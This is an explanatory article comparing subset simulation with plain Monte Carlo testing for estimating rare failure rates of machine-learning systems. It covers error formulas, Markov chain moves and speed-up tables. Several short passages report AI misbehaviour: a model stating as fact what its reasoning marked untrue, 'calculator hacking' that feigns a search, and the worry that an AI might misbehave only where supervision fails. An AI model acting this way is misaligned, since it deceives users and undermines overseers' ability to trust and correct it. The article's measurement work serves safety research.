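# Subset simulation for estimating rare failure probabilities of machine-learning systems, compared with plain Monte Carlo testing

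## Rare failures and the cost of finding them by plain testing

Subset simulation is a statistical method for estimating the probability of events that ordinary sampling would rarely produce. Structural engineers devised it to estimate how likely a building is to fail in an earthquake. Researchers have since tried it on machine-learning systems, where the rare event might be a misread image, a crash in simulated driving or a harmful reply from a chatbot. Plain Monte Carlo, also called brute-force testing, instead runs the system on a very large number of ordinary inputs and counts the failures. Advocates of subset simulation claim the same accuracy with a tenth or a hundredth of the runs, or even fewer. Judging that claim requires knowing how many runs plain Monte Carlo needs for a given accuracy.

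### What the probability refers to

A language model may, on a few odd prompts, keep generating text long after any useful answer would have ended. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) studied this fault in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* because such replies are rare but expensive to serve. They fixed a probability distribution over prompts, called the input distribution, counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each reply, and treated any reply at or above a chosen length as a failure. The failure probability, p, is the chance that a prompt drawn from the input distribution causes a failure. An evaluation is one run of the model on one prompt, and testing effort is measured by the number of evaluations.

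In this set-up the model always picks its most likely next token, so a given prompt always yields the same reply and only the choice of prompt is random. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead fix one prompt, let the model choose each token at random, and estimate how often the reply is, for instance, a toxic story. The same definitions cover both cases if we treat the random token choices as the input.

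A failure probability is meaningful only for a stated input distribution. Eshra and colleagues built artificial distributions by using a second language model to turn random numbers into strings of tokens, and their estimates varied substantially between distributions. They describe the results as controlled reference measures and warn against reading them as failure rates in deployment. Estimating the rate that real users will encounter requires sampling inputs that resemble their messages.

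Small values of p matter because some systems run very often. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's internal records of its consumer plans and reports that users were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025. At that volume, a behaviour that occurs in one message in a million occurs about 2,500 times a day.

Rare failures also matter for a reason unrelated to volume: an AI system that meant to subvert human supervision might misbehave only in the very rare cases where supervision was bound to fail. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Probabilistic Methods*, gives this as its reason for listing low-probability estimation as a research problem in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It takes the problem statement from a 2025 paper by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton: given a model and a formally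 specified input distribution, estimate the probability of some yes-or-no property of the output, even when that probability is too small for random sampling. Deliberate misbehaviour is harder to test for than failures that matter because of volume, since a tester who cannot say which situations would lead the system to misbehave cannot be sure that the input distribution includes them.

### The estimator and its error

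Plain Monte Carlo testing runs the system on N inputs drawn independently from the input distribution and estimates the failure probability as the fraction that fail.

Its error follows from the arithmetic of coin tosses. Score each run 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The expected score is p. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the expected squared score is also p, and the variance of one score is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging N independent scores leaves the expectation at p, which makes the estimator unbiased, and divides the variance by N. The relative error is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value:

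relative error = √(p(1 − p)/N) ÷ p = √((1 − p)/(Np))

When p is small, 1 − p is practically 1 and the formula for relative error simplifies to 1/√(Np), as Beck and Zuev (2015) point out in *Rare Event Simulation*. Np is the number of failures the tester can expect to see, so accuracy depends almost entirely on that number. With 100 expected failures, the relative error is 10%, and with 10 it is about 32%.

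A 10% error therefore requires Np to be about 100, so N must be about 100/p. For a failure probability of 0.00001, that is 10 million evaluations. Halving the error requires four times as many. Liu and colleagues give a figure of around a million samples for p near 0.00001, but they use a looser standard, since a million samples would contain about ten failures and give an error of about 32%. Quoted sample sizes for plain testing often differ in this way, and a speed-up that compares one method at 10% error with another at 32% is off by a factor of ten.

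### Few failures, or none

The formula contains p, which testers do not know, so they usually substitute their estimate of it. This works tolerably with a hundred failures but badly with three. With no failures, it does not work at all, because the estimate is zero and the formula would divide by zero.

The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval avoids the difficulty. If k of n runs failed, the upper end of the 95% interval is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 2.5%, and the lower end is the value at which the chance of k or more is 2.5%. The interval contains the true p at least 95% of the time whatever n and p are, but this guarantee makes it a little wider than necessary. Ten failures in a million runs give an interval from 4.8 to 18.4 per million. A hundred failures in ten million runs give the same estimate, 10 per million, with an interval from 8.1 to 12.2.

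With no failures, the lower end of the interval is zero and only the upper bound matters. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". (Testers who keep the 2.5% tail of the two-sided interval get 3.7/n.) Beck and Zuev also describe a Bayesian version that starts by treating every value of p as equally plausible. With zero failures, it gives practically the same bound.

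Under the rule, even a million runs without a failure are compatible with a p of three in a million, which would mean 7,500 failures a day at ChatGPT's 2025 volume.

| Failure probability p | Average evaluations per failure (1/p) | Clean evaluations for a 95% upper bound of p (3/p) | Evaluations for 10% relative error (100/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
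| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |

The third column often matters most. An operator who only needs to know that p is below some tolerable value needs about a thirtieth of the runs required for a 10% estimate, provided that none of this smaller set of runs fails.

### What plain testing does well

Aside from the number of tests it needs, plain Monte Carlo has properties that are hard to match. It is unbiased at any sample size, and its error depends only on the failure probability p and the sample size N. Beck and Zuev stress that the number of input dimensions and the shape of the failure region, which could even be a fractal, make no difference. For the same p and N, the error bar is the same whether an input is a million-pixel photograph or a fifty-turn conversation, and whether the failures form one cluster or a thousand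 scattered specks.

Plain Monte Carlo runs are also independent, so a tester can do them in parallel. Ten million evaluations at one second each would take one machine 116 days, but a thousand machines would finish in under three hours. Subset simulation has to work in stages, so comparing the two methods only by their number of evaluations leaves out this advantage of plain Monte Carlo.

Plain testing also doesn't need a severity score, a measure of how close a run came to failing, because a pass or fail verdict is enough. A tester can keep the outputs and grade them later against other definitions of failure without running the system again, whereas a method that steers its samples towards one kind of failure produces samples suited to that kind.

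### Plain testing on real traffic

The largest published exercise of this sort on language models comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most safety evaluations give limited evidence about how often a behaviour will occur after release, partly because evaluators choose prompts for their difficulty. Their alternative, deployment simulation, is plain Monte Carlo with recent traffic as the input distribution. They take de-identified conversations that users had with an earlier model, pick user turns uniformly at random, keep each conversation up to that point and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A second model then grades the reply for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of its rate after release.

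Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, forecast and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the realised rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. More samples or a better sampling method would not have corrected the error, because they would still have estimated the rate in the simulated environment.

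All of these behaviours were fairly common by the standards of the table above. For GPT-5.4, the realised rates ranged from 322 per 100,000 replies (stating as fact something it had marked as untrue in its reasoning) down to 2.2 (remarking in its reasoning that it is under evaluation). For extremist content, the forecast was 1.3 per 100,000 and the realised rate was 4.6. At the forecast rate, a sample of 200,000 conversations would contain only two or three cases, and an estimate based on them would have a relative error of 60 or 70% from chance alone.

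In these experiments, OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one message in 200,000. The limit is higher for unforeseen kinds of misbehaviour, because auditors don't know in advance what to look for. Williams and colleagues assumed that an audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times, allowed for up to ten new kinds, and accepted a 5% overall chance of missing one. With about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's actual deployment, the binomial distribution then gives a threshold of 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. If there were only one new kind and a single sighting were enough to catch it, the rule of three would give a threshold of about one in 230,000.

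Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations is unlikely to show a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing even one is a little under 10%. Measuring a one-in-a-million behaviour to within 10% would take 100 million conversations, more than 75 times their whole data set, and the grader would have to check every reply. Even if the grader wrongly flagged only one harmless reply in 100,000, it would raise ten false alarms for each real case. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the bias, which is the general strategy of rare-event methods.

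### The idea of subset simulation

Plain testing uses nearly all its evaluations on inputs that come nowhere near failing. Subset simulation uses a severity score to concentrate on inputs that come closer. For the over-long replies, the score is the length. Replies above some moderate length may make up a tenth of the total, replies above a greater length a tenth of those, and so on. If the failure threshold is five such steps out, p is 0.1^5, or 0.00001. Subset simulation therefore replaces one estimate that needs a very large sample with five that each need only a modest one.

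The idea comes from simulating particles passing through shielding. In 1951, Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described splitting a particle into several copies whenever it moved closer to the far side, with each copy carrying a share of the original's weight, so that more of the computation went to the few that might get through. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck brought the product of conditional probabilities to structural reliability, and gave the method its present name, in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001). One of their test cases was a five-storey building under uncertain earthquake shaking. Applied probabilists developed a very similar method called adaptive multilevel splitting. Some writers call subset simulation "subset sampling", and Eshra and colleagues classify it as sequential Monte Carlo, which is properly the name of a wider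 family of methods.

The first step needs only ordinary random inputs, but every later step needs inputs from a region that is already rare, and plain sampling is an inefficient way to find them. Au and Beck generated these inputs with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces each new sample by making a small random change to an existing one. These samples resemble one another, so the simple error formula for independent runs no longer applies.

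## Setting up and running a subset simulation, step by step

Subset simulation is a short loop, but the tester must first choose an input distribution and a severity score. The distribution must allow small random moves as well as fresh draws, and the score must rise gradually as a run gets closer to failing.

A simple system illustrates the whole loop. Its input is one random number from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and it fails whenever that number exceeds 4.265. We can calculate from the normal distribution that the failure probability is 0.00001, and check the simulation's estimate against it.

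### An input distribution that allows small moves

Plain Monte Carlo needs only independent draws. Subset simulation also requires slightly changing existing inputs and accepting or rejecting each change in a way that preserves the distribution. The tester must therefore either know how probable the changed input is relative to the original or use a type of move that preserves the distribution automatically.

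Independent normal random numbers meet this requirement, and most implementations work with a list of them. Zuev (2015) points out in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* that a computer simulation always starts from independent random numbers, even when it builds dependent quantities from them. The tester can therefore run the method on those underlying numbers. If pedestrians in a driving simulation walk at 1.4 metres per second on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the simulator can compute the speed as 1.4 + 0.2z, where z is a standard normal number, so a small step in z makes a small change in speed. For a language model, the tester needs a way to turn random numbers into prompts, such as the map that Eshra and colleagues built with a second model.

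Subset simulation cannot work directly with a file of logged conversations, which are often the inputs that best represent real use. Sampling from such a file is easy, which is why OpenAI could use one for deployment simulation. But a slightly edited conversation is no longer in the file, and nobody knows how likely a user would have been to write it. A tester could train a generative model on the traffic and sample from that, but p would then refer to the generative model's conversations, not the users'.

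### A score with something to climb

A graded score shows which runs came closest to failure, even when every run passes. In the normal example, the chance of even one failure in the first 1,000 runs is about 1%, so a tester who records only pass or fail will almost certainly see 1,000 passes and have no way to rank them.

For an image classifier, a natural score is the margin, which is the classifier's score for the highest-scoring wrong label minus its score for the correct one. The margin reaches zero at the point where the classifier starts to get the image wrong. In simulated driving, the score may be the closest distance between the car and any obstacle, negated so that a smaller gap counts as more severe. For over-long replies, the score is the number of tokens, and for harmful replies it can be the probability of harm assigned by a second language model used as a judge. In the normal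 example, the score is the number itself.

Subset simulation sets its intermediate thresholds by sorting the samples by score, so only the ranking of the scores matters. Taking the logarithm of every score would leave the simulation essentially unchanged, and a judge's probabilities need not be calibrated. However, the score must reach the failure threshold for exactly those samples that count as failures. If failure means that a human reviewer would object, but the tester uses a judge's probability above 0.9 as the criterion, the simulation estimates how often the judge's probability exceeds 0.9.

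Some systems can fail in several ways, and Beck and Zuev show how to combine them in one score. Each measurement is divided by its limit, and the score is the largest ratio, which exceeds 1 when any limit is broken. If failure requires breaking all the limits together, the score is the smallest ratio instead.

Coarse scores cause trouble even when higher scores do indicate that a reply is closer to failure. Suppose a judge grades replies from 1 to 5 and gives 700 of the first 1,000 replies a 1, 260 a 2 and 40 a 3 or higher. No threshold separates the top 100, because keeping scores of 3 or higher leaves 40 samples and keeping scores of 2 or higher leaves 300. The tester can accept either cut and use the actual share, 0.04 or 0.3, in the product, but the score still gives no guidance within a large block of tied samples. Chan, Papaioannou and Straub discuss the same difficulty in *An adaptive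 subset simulation algorithm for system reliability analysis*, for networks whose parts either work or do not, where the score moves in jumps. They warn that the standard algorithm, with its fixed level probability and fixed sample size, can perform poorly in such cases. A finely graded score may instead lead the samples away from the real failures, and the estimate can then be far too low.

### Systems with random output

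When a language model samples its tokens at random, the same prompt may produce 40 tokens on one run and 4,000 on the next, so the prompt has no single score to compare with a threshold.

The remedy is again to treat the random numbers that determine the token choices as part of the input. The prompt and those numbers together determine the reply, and the Markov chain moves through combinations of the two. Beck and Zuev do the same for engineering models with uncertain parameters, adding the parameters to the list of random inputs and leaving the equations unchanged.

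Many commercial services do not let a tester set the random numbers. In that case, the chain can treat the prompt and the reply as a pair. Each move proposes a nearby prompt, has the model write a new reply, and accepts or rejects the two together. This still samples from the right distribution because the model draws the reply with the right probabilities. However, the new reply does not keep the random choices that helped the old one score highly, so if a high score depends more on those choices than on the prompt, most moves will be rejected.

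After a failed move, the chain must keep the old prompt, reply and score. Rerunning the old prompt could produce a reply that scores below the threshold, and the sample would then no longer belong to the level.

### The loop

This run uses N = 1,000 samples per level and a level probability p0 of 0.1. It begins with plain Monte Carlo testing on 1,000 inputs. The first threshold is halfway between the 100th and 101st highest scores. In the normal example, it should be near 1.28, which a standard normal variable exceeds 10% of the time. Since 100 of the 1,000 samples lie above the threshold, the estimated probability of reaching this level is 0.1.

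The method discards the 900 samples below the threshold of 1.28 and uses the 100 above it as seeds. Each seed starts a Markov chain of ten samples, including the seed. The chain gets each new sample by making a small random move from the current one. If the move would fall below the threshold, the chain rejects it and counts the current sample again. The 100 chains give 1,000 samples, all above the threshold, for at most 900 new evaluations.

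The tester treats these 1,000 samples as before. The best 100 should lie above about 2.33. A standard normal number exceeds that value 1% of the time, which is 10% of the times it exceeds 1.28. These 100 samples seed the next round, and the next two thresholds should be near 3.09 and 3.72. About 100 of the 1,000 samples above 3.72 should exceed 4.265, which makes them failures, so the loop ends.

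| Samples drawn from | Expected threshold for the top tenth | New evaluations | Total so far | Probability of exceeding the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole distribution | 1.28 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Above 1.28 | 2.33 | 900 | 1,900 | 0.01 |
| Above 2.33 | 3.09 | 900 | 2,800 | 0.001 |
| Above 3.09 | 3.72 | 900 | 3,700 | 0.0001 |
| Above 3.72 | 4.265 (failure) | 900 | 4,600 | 0.00001 |

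To turn the run into an estimate, write F₁, F₂ and so on for the levels, with failure itself as level m. Because each level lies inside the one before,

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(failure given Fₘ₋₁).

The sorting makes the estimate of every factor except the last equal to p0. The last factor is the share of failures among the final N samples. If n_F of them fail, the estimate is

estimated p = p0^(m−1) × n_F/N.

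The normal example has five levels, so m − 1 is 4. If 130 of the last 1,000 samples exceed 4.265, the estimate is 0.0001 × 0.13, or 0.000013. The first round takes N evaluations and each of the others takes (1 − p0)N, for a total of 1,000 + 4 × 900 = 4,600.

Under Zuev's rule, a run stops once failures make up at least a share p0 of the current samples. The normal example is right at this boundary, because the expected number of failures in the fifth round is 100. Roughly half of all runs will have fewer and need another level. In those runs, the next threshold is just below 4.265, most of the new samples fail, and the estimate is 0.00001 times a fraction not far below 1. Each of these runs uses 5,500 evaluations.

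Every factor except the last is always 0.1, so you can tell little about the error from the list of factors. The thresholds, however, vary randomly between runs. With 1,000 independent draws, the first threshold varies around 1.28 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. If it is 1.33, the true probability of exceeding it is 0.092, but the formula still uses 0.1. Later thresholds add further errors.

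The number of samples needed grows slowly as failures become rarer, because each tenfold drop in p adds only one level. Zuev demonstrates this with the sum of two standard normal numbers and a failure threshold of 9, which puts p at about one in ten billion. With 1,000 samples per level, his run needed 9,100 samples and estimated p at 1.58 in ten billion. Plain Monte Carlo with 9,100 samples would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how much the estimate varies.

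A run also estimates the whole tail of the score distribution. In a study of over-long replies, for example, it would give the probability of exceeding each intermediate length as well as the final one. The last round also produces failing inputs that developers can examine, though many will be near-copies from the same chain.

### Moves that stay within a level

The seeds are valid samples from their level, so the Markov chain must generate more without distorting the distribution. The classic method is the Metropolis algorithm, which applies two tests to each proposed move.

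For example, a chain in the level above 1.28 might start from a seed at 1.40 and propose a step to 1.90. The density test compares how likely the input distribution is to produce the two values. A standard normal number is 0.44 times as likely to fall near 1.90 as near 1.40, so the proposal passes with probability 0.44. A proposal towards a likelier value always passes. For the level test, the algorithm then runs the system and checks that the score is still above the threshold. A proposal of 1.90 passes this test, but a proposal of 0.90 would pass the density test and fail the level test. If a proposal fails either test, the chain stays at 1.40 and counts that value again.

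These rules preserve the distribution because equal numbers of samples move in each direction between any two points. The correct distribution has 0.44 times as many samples near 1.90 as near 1.40. The algorithm accepts every proposed step from 1.90 down to 1.40 but only 44% of those from 1.40 up to 1.90, so the proportions stay the same. Repeats have to be counted because proposals from samples close to the threshold fail the level test more often, and leaving out the resulting repeats would underrepresent that region.

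Subset simulation does not need the warm-up period that Markov chain methods usually need because an arbitrary starting point may be unrepresentative. The seeds at 1.28 are ordinary draws that exceeded the threshold, so they already follow the distribution of the new level. Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues (2015), in *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation*, note that researchers had added unnecessary steps to deal with warm-up.

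#### Why ordinary Metropolis fails with many coordinates

The Metropolis algorithm works well on a single number but can fail on an image or a long random input, which may have thousands of coordinates. With 1,000 independent standard normal coordinates, the squared coordinates of a typical point sum to about 1,000. If a proposal adds an independent standard normal step to every coordinate, the sum rises to about 2,000, and the density falls by a factor of about e^500. The density test rejects practically every such proposal, so the chain hardly moves.

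Shorter steps get the chain moving again, but slowly. Papaioannou and colleagues cite a classic result that the efficiency of the best-tuned Metropolis algorithm is about 0.331 divided by the number of coordinates. With 1,000 coordinates, the chain would need about 3,000 steps to give as much information as one independent draw, so the samples in a chain of ten would be nearly identical.

Au and Beck devised a component-wise move, also called the modified Metropolis algorithm, to avoid this. It proposes a change to each coordinate and applies the density test to each change separately. With steps of standard deviation 1, about 70% of the coordinates change. The algorithm then assembles the new input, runs the system once and applies the level test. The density tests need no evaluations, so a move needs only one, however many coordinates there are. When there are many coordinates, the chance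 that none of them changes is negligible.

The move requires coordinates that are independent under the input distribution, which is the main reason for working with the underlying random numbers. Zuev points out that each coordinate can have any known one-dimensional distribution, not just a normal one. He also applied the method to a sum of 1,000 normally distributed numbers. The estimates, averaged over 100 runs with 3,000 samples per level, almost coincided with the exact probabilities.

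#### Conditional sampling

Papaioannou and colleagues propose a simpler move for standard normal coordinates that dispenses with the density test. From the current value u of a coordinate, it computes

v = ρu + √(1 − ρ²) × z,

where z is a fresh standard normal number and ρ lies between 0 and 1. If u is standard normal, v is too, because its variance is ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1. The proposal therefore follows the input distribution automatically, and only the level test remains. A value of ρ close to 1 gives small steps, and a value of 0 gives a completely fresh draw.

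With ρ = 0.8, proposals from a seed at 1.40 have mean 1.12 and standard deviation 0.6, and about 39% of them exceed 1.28. The same setting works less well at higher thresholds. From a seed at 3.85, proposals have mean 3.08, and only 14% exceed 3.72. Raising ρ to 0.95 increases that share to 42% but shortens the steps.

Papaioannou and colleagues compared the moves on test problems from structural reliability, using 1,000 samples per level and 500 repeated runs for each setting. In one problem where they varied the number of coordinates, conditional sampling had a smaller error than the component-wise move when there were few coordinates, and about the same error when there were more than five. With few coordinates, the component-wise move sometimes leaves all of them unchanged and can skip the evaluation, so the two moves still needed a similar number of evaluations to reach the same error.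 Conditional sampling appeals to testers mainly because it takes one line of code and has one setting.

The same comparison showed that one published variant gave biased estimates because it redrew the proposal until one passed the density test, which upsets the balance of moves between points. The bias tended to grow as the number of coordinates rose and the failure probability fell. Anyone who designs a new move, such as one that edits prompts, has to show that it preserves the input distribution, and a high acceptance rate is not evidence that it does.

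#### Restarting a simulation partway through

For a simulation that unfolds over time, Beck and Zuev describe a way to generate samples without Markov chain Monte Carlo. The tester copies an existing run up to the moment it first crossed the level's threshold, then redraws only the randomness that comes afterwards. In a driving simulation, this might mean restarting from the moment the gap to the car in front first shrank to ten metres. The new run is certain to stay in the level because it has already crossed the threshold, and the computer does not have to simulate the early part again.

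The copies share all conditions fixed at the start, such as the weather or the road layout. If failures depend mainly on those conditions, restarting cannot vary them, but Markov chain moves can. A hybrid method uses both restarting and Markov chain moves. Beck and Zuev report that it was slightly more accurate than the Markov chain version on a set of dynamic benchmark problems, for the same computing effort.

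### Choosing the settings

#### Level probability

A smaller p0 means fewer levels, but each level needs more samples because fewer survive as seeds. In *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011) calculated that, for a fixed total number of samples, the error is lowest when p0 is about 0.2 and nearly as low anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. By their formula, the relative error at 0.1 is about 5% larger than at 0.2 (21% instead of 20%, for example).

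That calculation assumes N new evaluations at every level. In *Bayesian subset simulation*, Bect, Li and Vazquez (2016) consider the case where the kept samples pass to the next level without being evaluated again, as the seeds do in the loop above. A larger p0 then means fewer new evaluations per level, so the best value rises to 0.63 for a failure probability of 0.01 and approaches 1 as failures become rarer. They add that the error depends only weakly on p0 as long as p0 is not below about 0.1. Both calculations assume that p0 doesn't affect how closely samples resemble each other, so neither justifies fine-tuning it. 0.1 is a safe default, and it conveniently gives chains of ten.

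#### Samples per level

N determines how precisely the run places each threshold and how many seeds it keeps at each level. At p0 = 0.1, an N of 1,000 gives 100 seeds, while an N of 100 gives only ten. With ten seeds, the whole sample may descend from one or two of them after a few levels, which leaves little chance of covering separate kinds of failure. The published demonstrations by Zuev and his colleagues use between 300 and 3,000 samples per level. The number of evaluations is proportional to N, so a tester with a fixed number of evaluations can choose N by guessing how many levels the run will need. For example, 20,000 evaluations spread over five levels at p0 = 0.1 allow an N of about 4,300.

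#### Step size

Very small steps nearly always stay within the level but produce samples that hardly differ, while very large steps nearly always fail, so the chain keeps repeating the same sample. The acceptance rate, the share of moves that pass the level test, shows whether the steps are too small or too large. Zuev and colleagues recommend keeping it between 30% and 50%. They found that efficiency changes little within that range but is quite sensitive to the step size itself, and that the best step size varies between problems and between levels. In two test problems with 1,000 coordinates and a failure probability of one in a million, optimal steps cut the relative error by about a fifth compared with a fixed step of standard deviation 1.

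Papaioannou and colleagues adjust the step size during the run, aiming for an acceptance rate of 44%. They shuffle the seeds, run the first 10 or 20% of the chains, and compare the acceptance rate with the target. The step size, √(1 − ρ²), starts at 0.6, which corresponds to ρ = 0.8. If only 20% of the first moves are accepted, the algorithm multiplies the step size by e^(0.20 − 0.44), or about 0.79, which raises ρ to 0.88 for the next batch of chains. Later adjustments are smaller. In their tests, the adaptive version had a lower error than either fixed-step method.

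To keep such adjustments from distorting the estimate, the step size may change only between chains, and the seeds must be in random order. Without random ordering, the highest-scoring seeds might all get one step size and the lowest-scoring ones another, for instance.

Sometimes failure depends mainly on a few coordinates. The seeds vary little in those coordinates and widely in the others, so Papaioannou and colleagues set each coordinate's step size from its spread among the seeds. Important coordinates then take smaller steps than unimportant ones. This helped when two coordinates out of 100 dominated. The researchers prefer a common step size when all coordinates matter about equally, because differences in spread are then mostly noise.

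#### Moves per sample

Au and Beck's chains make one move for each new sample. Bect and colleagues instead describe copying the kept samples at random until there are N again, then moving every copy. With one move per copy, the normal example would take 1,000 + 4 × 1,000 = 5,000 evaluations, but at an acceptance rate of 44%, more than half the copies would stay where they started. Five moves per copy would separate them better but raise the total to 21,000.

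The choice also affects how long the run takes. A hundred chains can run in parallel, but the nine moves within each chain must run one after another, so the normal example needs 1 + 4 × 9 = 37 rounds of evaluations. If the tester uses copies and moves each one only once, it needs five rounds. A tester with a thousand machines might accept the extra evaluations to finish sooner.

### Replacing only the worst sample

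The loop above replaces 90% of the samples at each level, but in the limiting case the method replaces only one. Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011), in *Simulation and estimation of extreme quantiles and extreme probabilities*, analysed an algorithm of this kind and tried it on a digital watermarking problem. The *Subset sampling method* page in the documentation of OpenTURNS, an open-source statistics library, lists it as the Last Particle Algorithm. Proppe (2017) calls this limiting case "moving particles".

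The algorithm draws N inputs and finds the one with the lowest score, which becomes the current threshold. It deletes that sample, copies one of the others at random and moves the copy several times by Markov chain Monte Carlo, rejecting any move to a score below the current threshold. It then repeats these steps from the new lowest score, and stops when the lowest score has reached the failure threshold.

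Each deletion removes one sample in N, so it multiplies the estimated probability by 1 − 1/N. After J deletions the estimate is

estimated p = (1 − 1/N)^J.

With N = 1,000, the normal example needs about 11,500 deletions, and 0.999 to the power 11,500 is indeed about 0.00001.

That number comes from measuring severity on a logarithmic scale. If we replace each score with −ln of the probability of exceeding it, ordinary samples follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, however the original scores were distributed. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so the distance by which a sample overshoots any threshold also averages 1, and the smallest overshoot among N independent samples averages 1/N. Failure lies at −ln(0.00001), or 11.5, so reaching it takes about 11.5 × N deletions. If the replacements were independent, the number of deletions would follow a Poisson distribution. This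 lets Guyader and colleagues describe the distribution of the estimate exactly, whereas the usual analysis of subset simulation relies on approximations.

In practice, a replacement begins as a copy of another sample, and it takes several moves to make the two reasonably independent. The normal example takes about 12,500 evaluations with one move per replacement and about 116,000 with ten. When the moves mix well, the error is smaller than that of the 4,600-evaluation run, so the totals are not directly comparable. The basic algorithm is also impractical for slow systems because it replaces samples one after another, in thousands of steps. Adaptive multilevel splitting usually eases this by deleting a fixed number of the lowest-scoring samples at once. Deleting 100 out of 1,000 corresponds to a p0 of 0.9, and deleting 900 brings it back to 0.1.

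## How many evaluations it saves at the same error

In the normal example, plain testing would need about 140 times as many evaluations as subset simulation for the same error. Subset simulation took 4,600 evaluations to estimate a failure probability of 0.00001 with a relative error of about 40%, which plain testing reaches with about 650,000. Plain testing needs 10 million evaluations for a relative error of 10%, but comparing that number with 4,600 would overstate the saving as more than 2,000-fold, because the two errors differ.

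A fair way to compare the two methods is to divide the number of evaluations plain Monte Carlo needs by the number subset simulation needs for the same relative error. This speed-up depends on the failure probability, how correlated the Markov chain samples are, and how the errors at different levels combine.

### The error of a product

Subset simulation multiplies several level probabilities, so their relative errors approximately add when they are small. For example, if the first estimate is 10% too high and the second is 5% too low, the product is 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 times the true value, or 4.5% too high, which is close to 10 − 5. If the errors at different levels are also uncorrelated, their variances add, so the squared relative error of the whole estimate is approximately the sum of the squared relative errors of the levels.

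The first level uses independent samples, so the plain Monte Carlo formula applies, with the level's probability p₁ in place of p. The squared relative error is (1 − p₁)/(p₁N). For p₁ = 0.1 and N = 1,000, this is 0.009, a relative error of 9.5%. The algorithm fixes the share of samples that exceed the threshold and lets the threshold vary, so the true probability of exceeding the threshold varies by about 9.5% from run to run.

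At later levels, the similarity between Markov chain samples adds to the error. Zuev and colleagues use a correction that Au and Beck derived, which multiplies the variance at level i by 1 + γᵢ:

squared relative error ≈ sum over levels of (1 − pᵢ)(1 + γᵢ)/(pᵢN)

The correlation factor γ summarises the dependence within a chain. Score each sample 1 if it exceeds the next threshold and 0 if it doesn't, and let ρ(k) be the correlation between the scores of two samples k steps apart. For chains of n samples,

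γ = 2 × the sum of (1 − k/n) × ρ(k), for k from 1 to n − 1.

Independent samples give γ = 0. If all ten samples in every chain were identical, each ρ(k) would be 1 and γ would be 9, so 1,000 samples would be only as informative as the 100 seeds. With a γ of 3, 1,000 samples are as informative as 250 independent ones. If the correlation shrinks by the same factor at every step along the chain, a γ of 3 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69 between neighbouring samples.

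The formula also assumes that separate chains are unrelated. Zuev and colleagues warn that this may not be true, because the chains' seeds may depend on one another. For instance, two seeds can be successive samples from the same chain at the previous level.

### How the cost grows as failures become rarer

If every level has the same probability p0, a run needs m = ln p/ln p0 levels. Assume for the moment that γ is the same at each of them. The sum then consists of m identical terms:

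squared relative error ≈ m(1 − p0)(1 + γ)/(p0N)

Each extra level adds another term to the squared relative error, so N must grow in proportion to m to hold the error fixed. The run has m levels of N samples each, so the total number of evaluations grows as m², or equivalently as (ln p)².

This assumes that an overestimate at one level doesn't make an overestimate at the next more likely. But each level is grown from the best samples of the previous one, so if one level happens to contain too many inputs of one kind, the next will too. In the worst case, the errors are perfectly correlated, so the relative errors add instead of their squares, and the squared error grows as m². To keep the error the same, N must then grow as m², and the total number of evaluations as m³.

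In Au and Beck's analysis, the number of evaluations needed for a fixed error is proportional to (ln 1/p)^r, with r between 2 and 3. Beck and Zuev report that in numerical experiments r = 2 is a good approximation, and γ is about 3 if the tester chooses the step sizes well.

Going from a failure probability of one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the number of levels. To keep the same error, subset simulation then needs four times as many evaluations if r is 2 and eight times as many if r is 3, while plain Monte Carlo testing needs a thousand times as many.

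### The speed-up, case by case

The table below applies the error formula to runs with N = 1,000 and p0 = 0.1, with γ set to 0 at the first level and 3 at all later ones. The first level contributes 0.009 to the squared relative error, and each later level contributes 0.036. For five levels the total is 0.153, which gives a relative error of 39%.

| Failure probability | Levels | Relative error | Evaluations, subset simulation | Evaluations, plain testing at the same error | Speed-up |
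|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 21% | 1,900 | 2,200 | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 28% | 2,800 | 12,300 | 4.4 |
| 0.0001 | 4 | 34% | 3,700 | 85,500 | 23 |
| 0.00001 | 5 | 39% | 4,600 | 654,000 | 140 |
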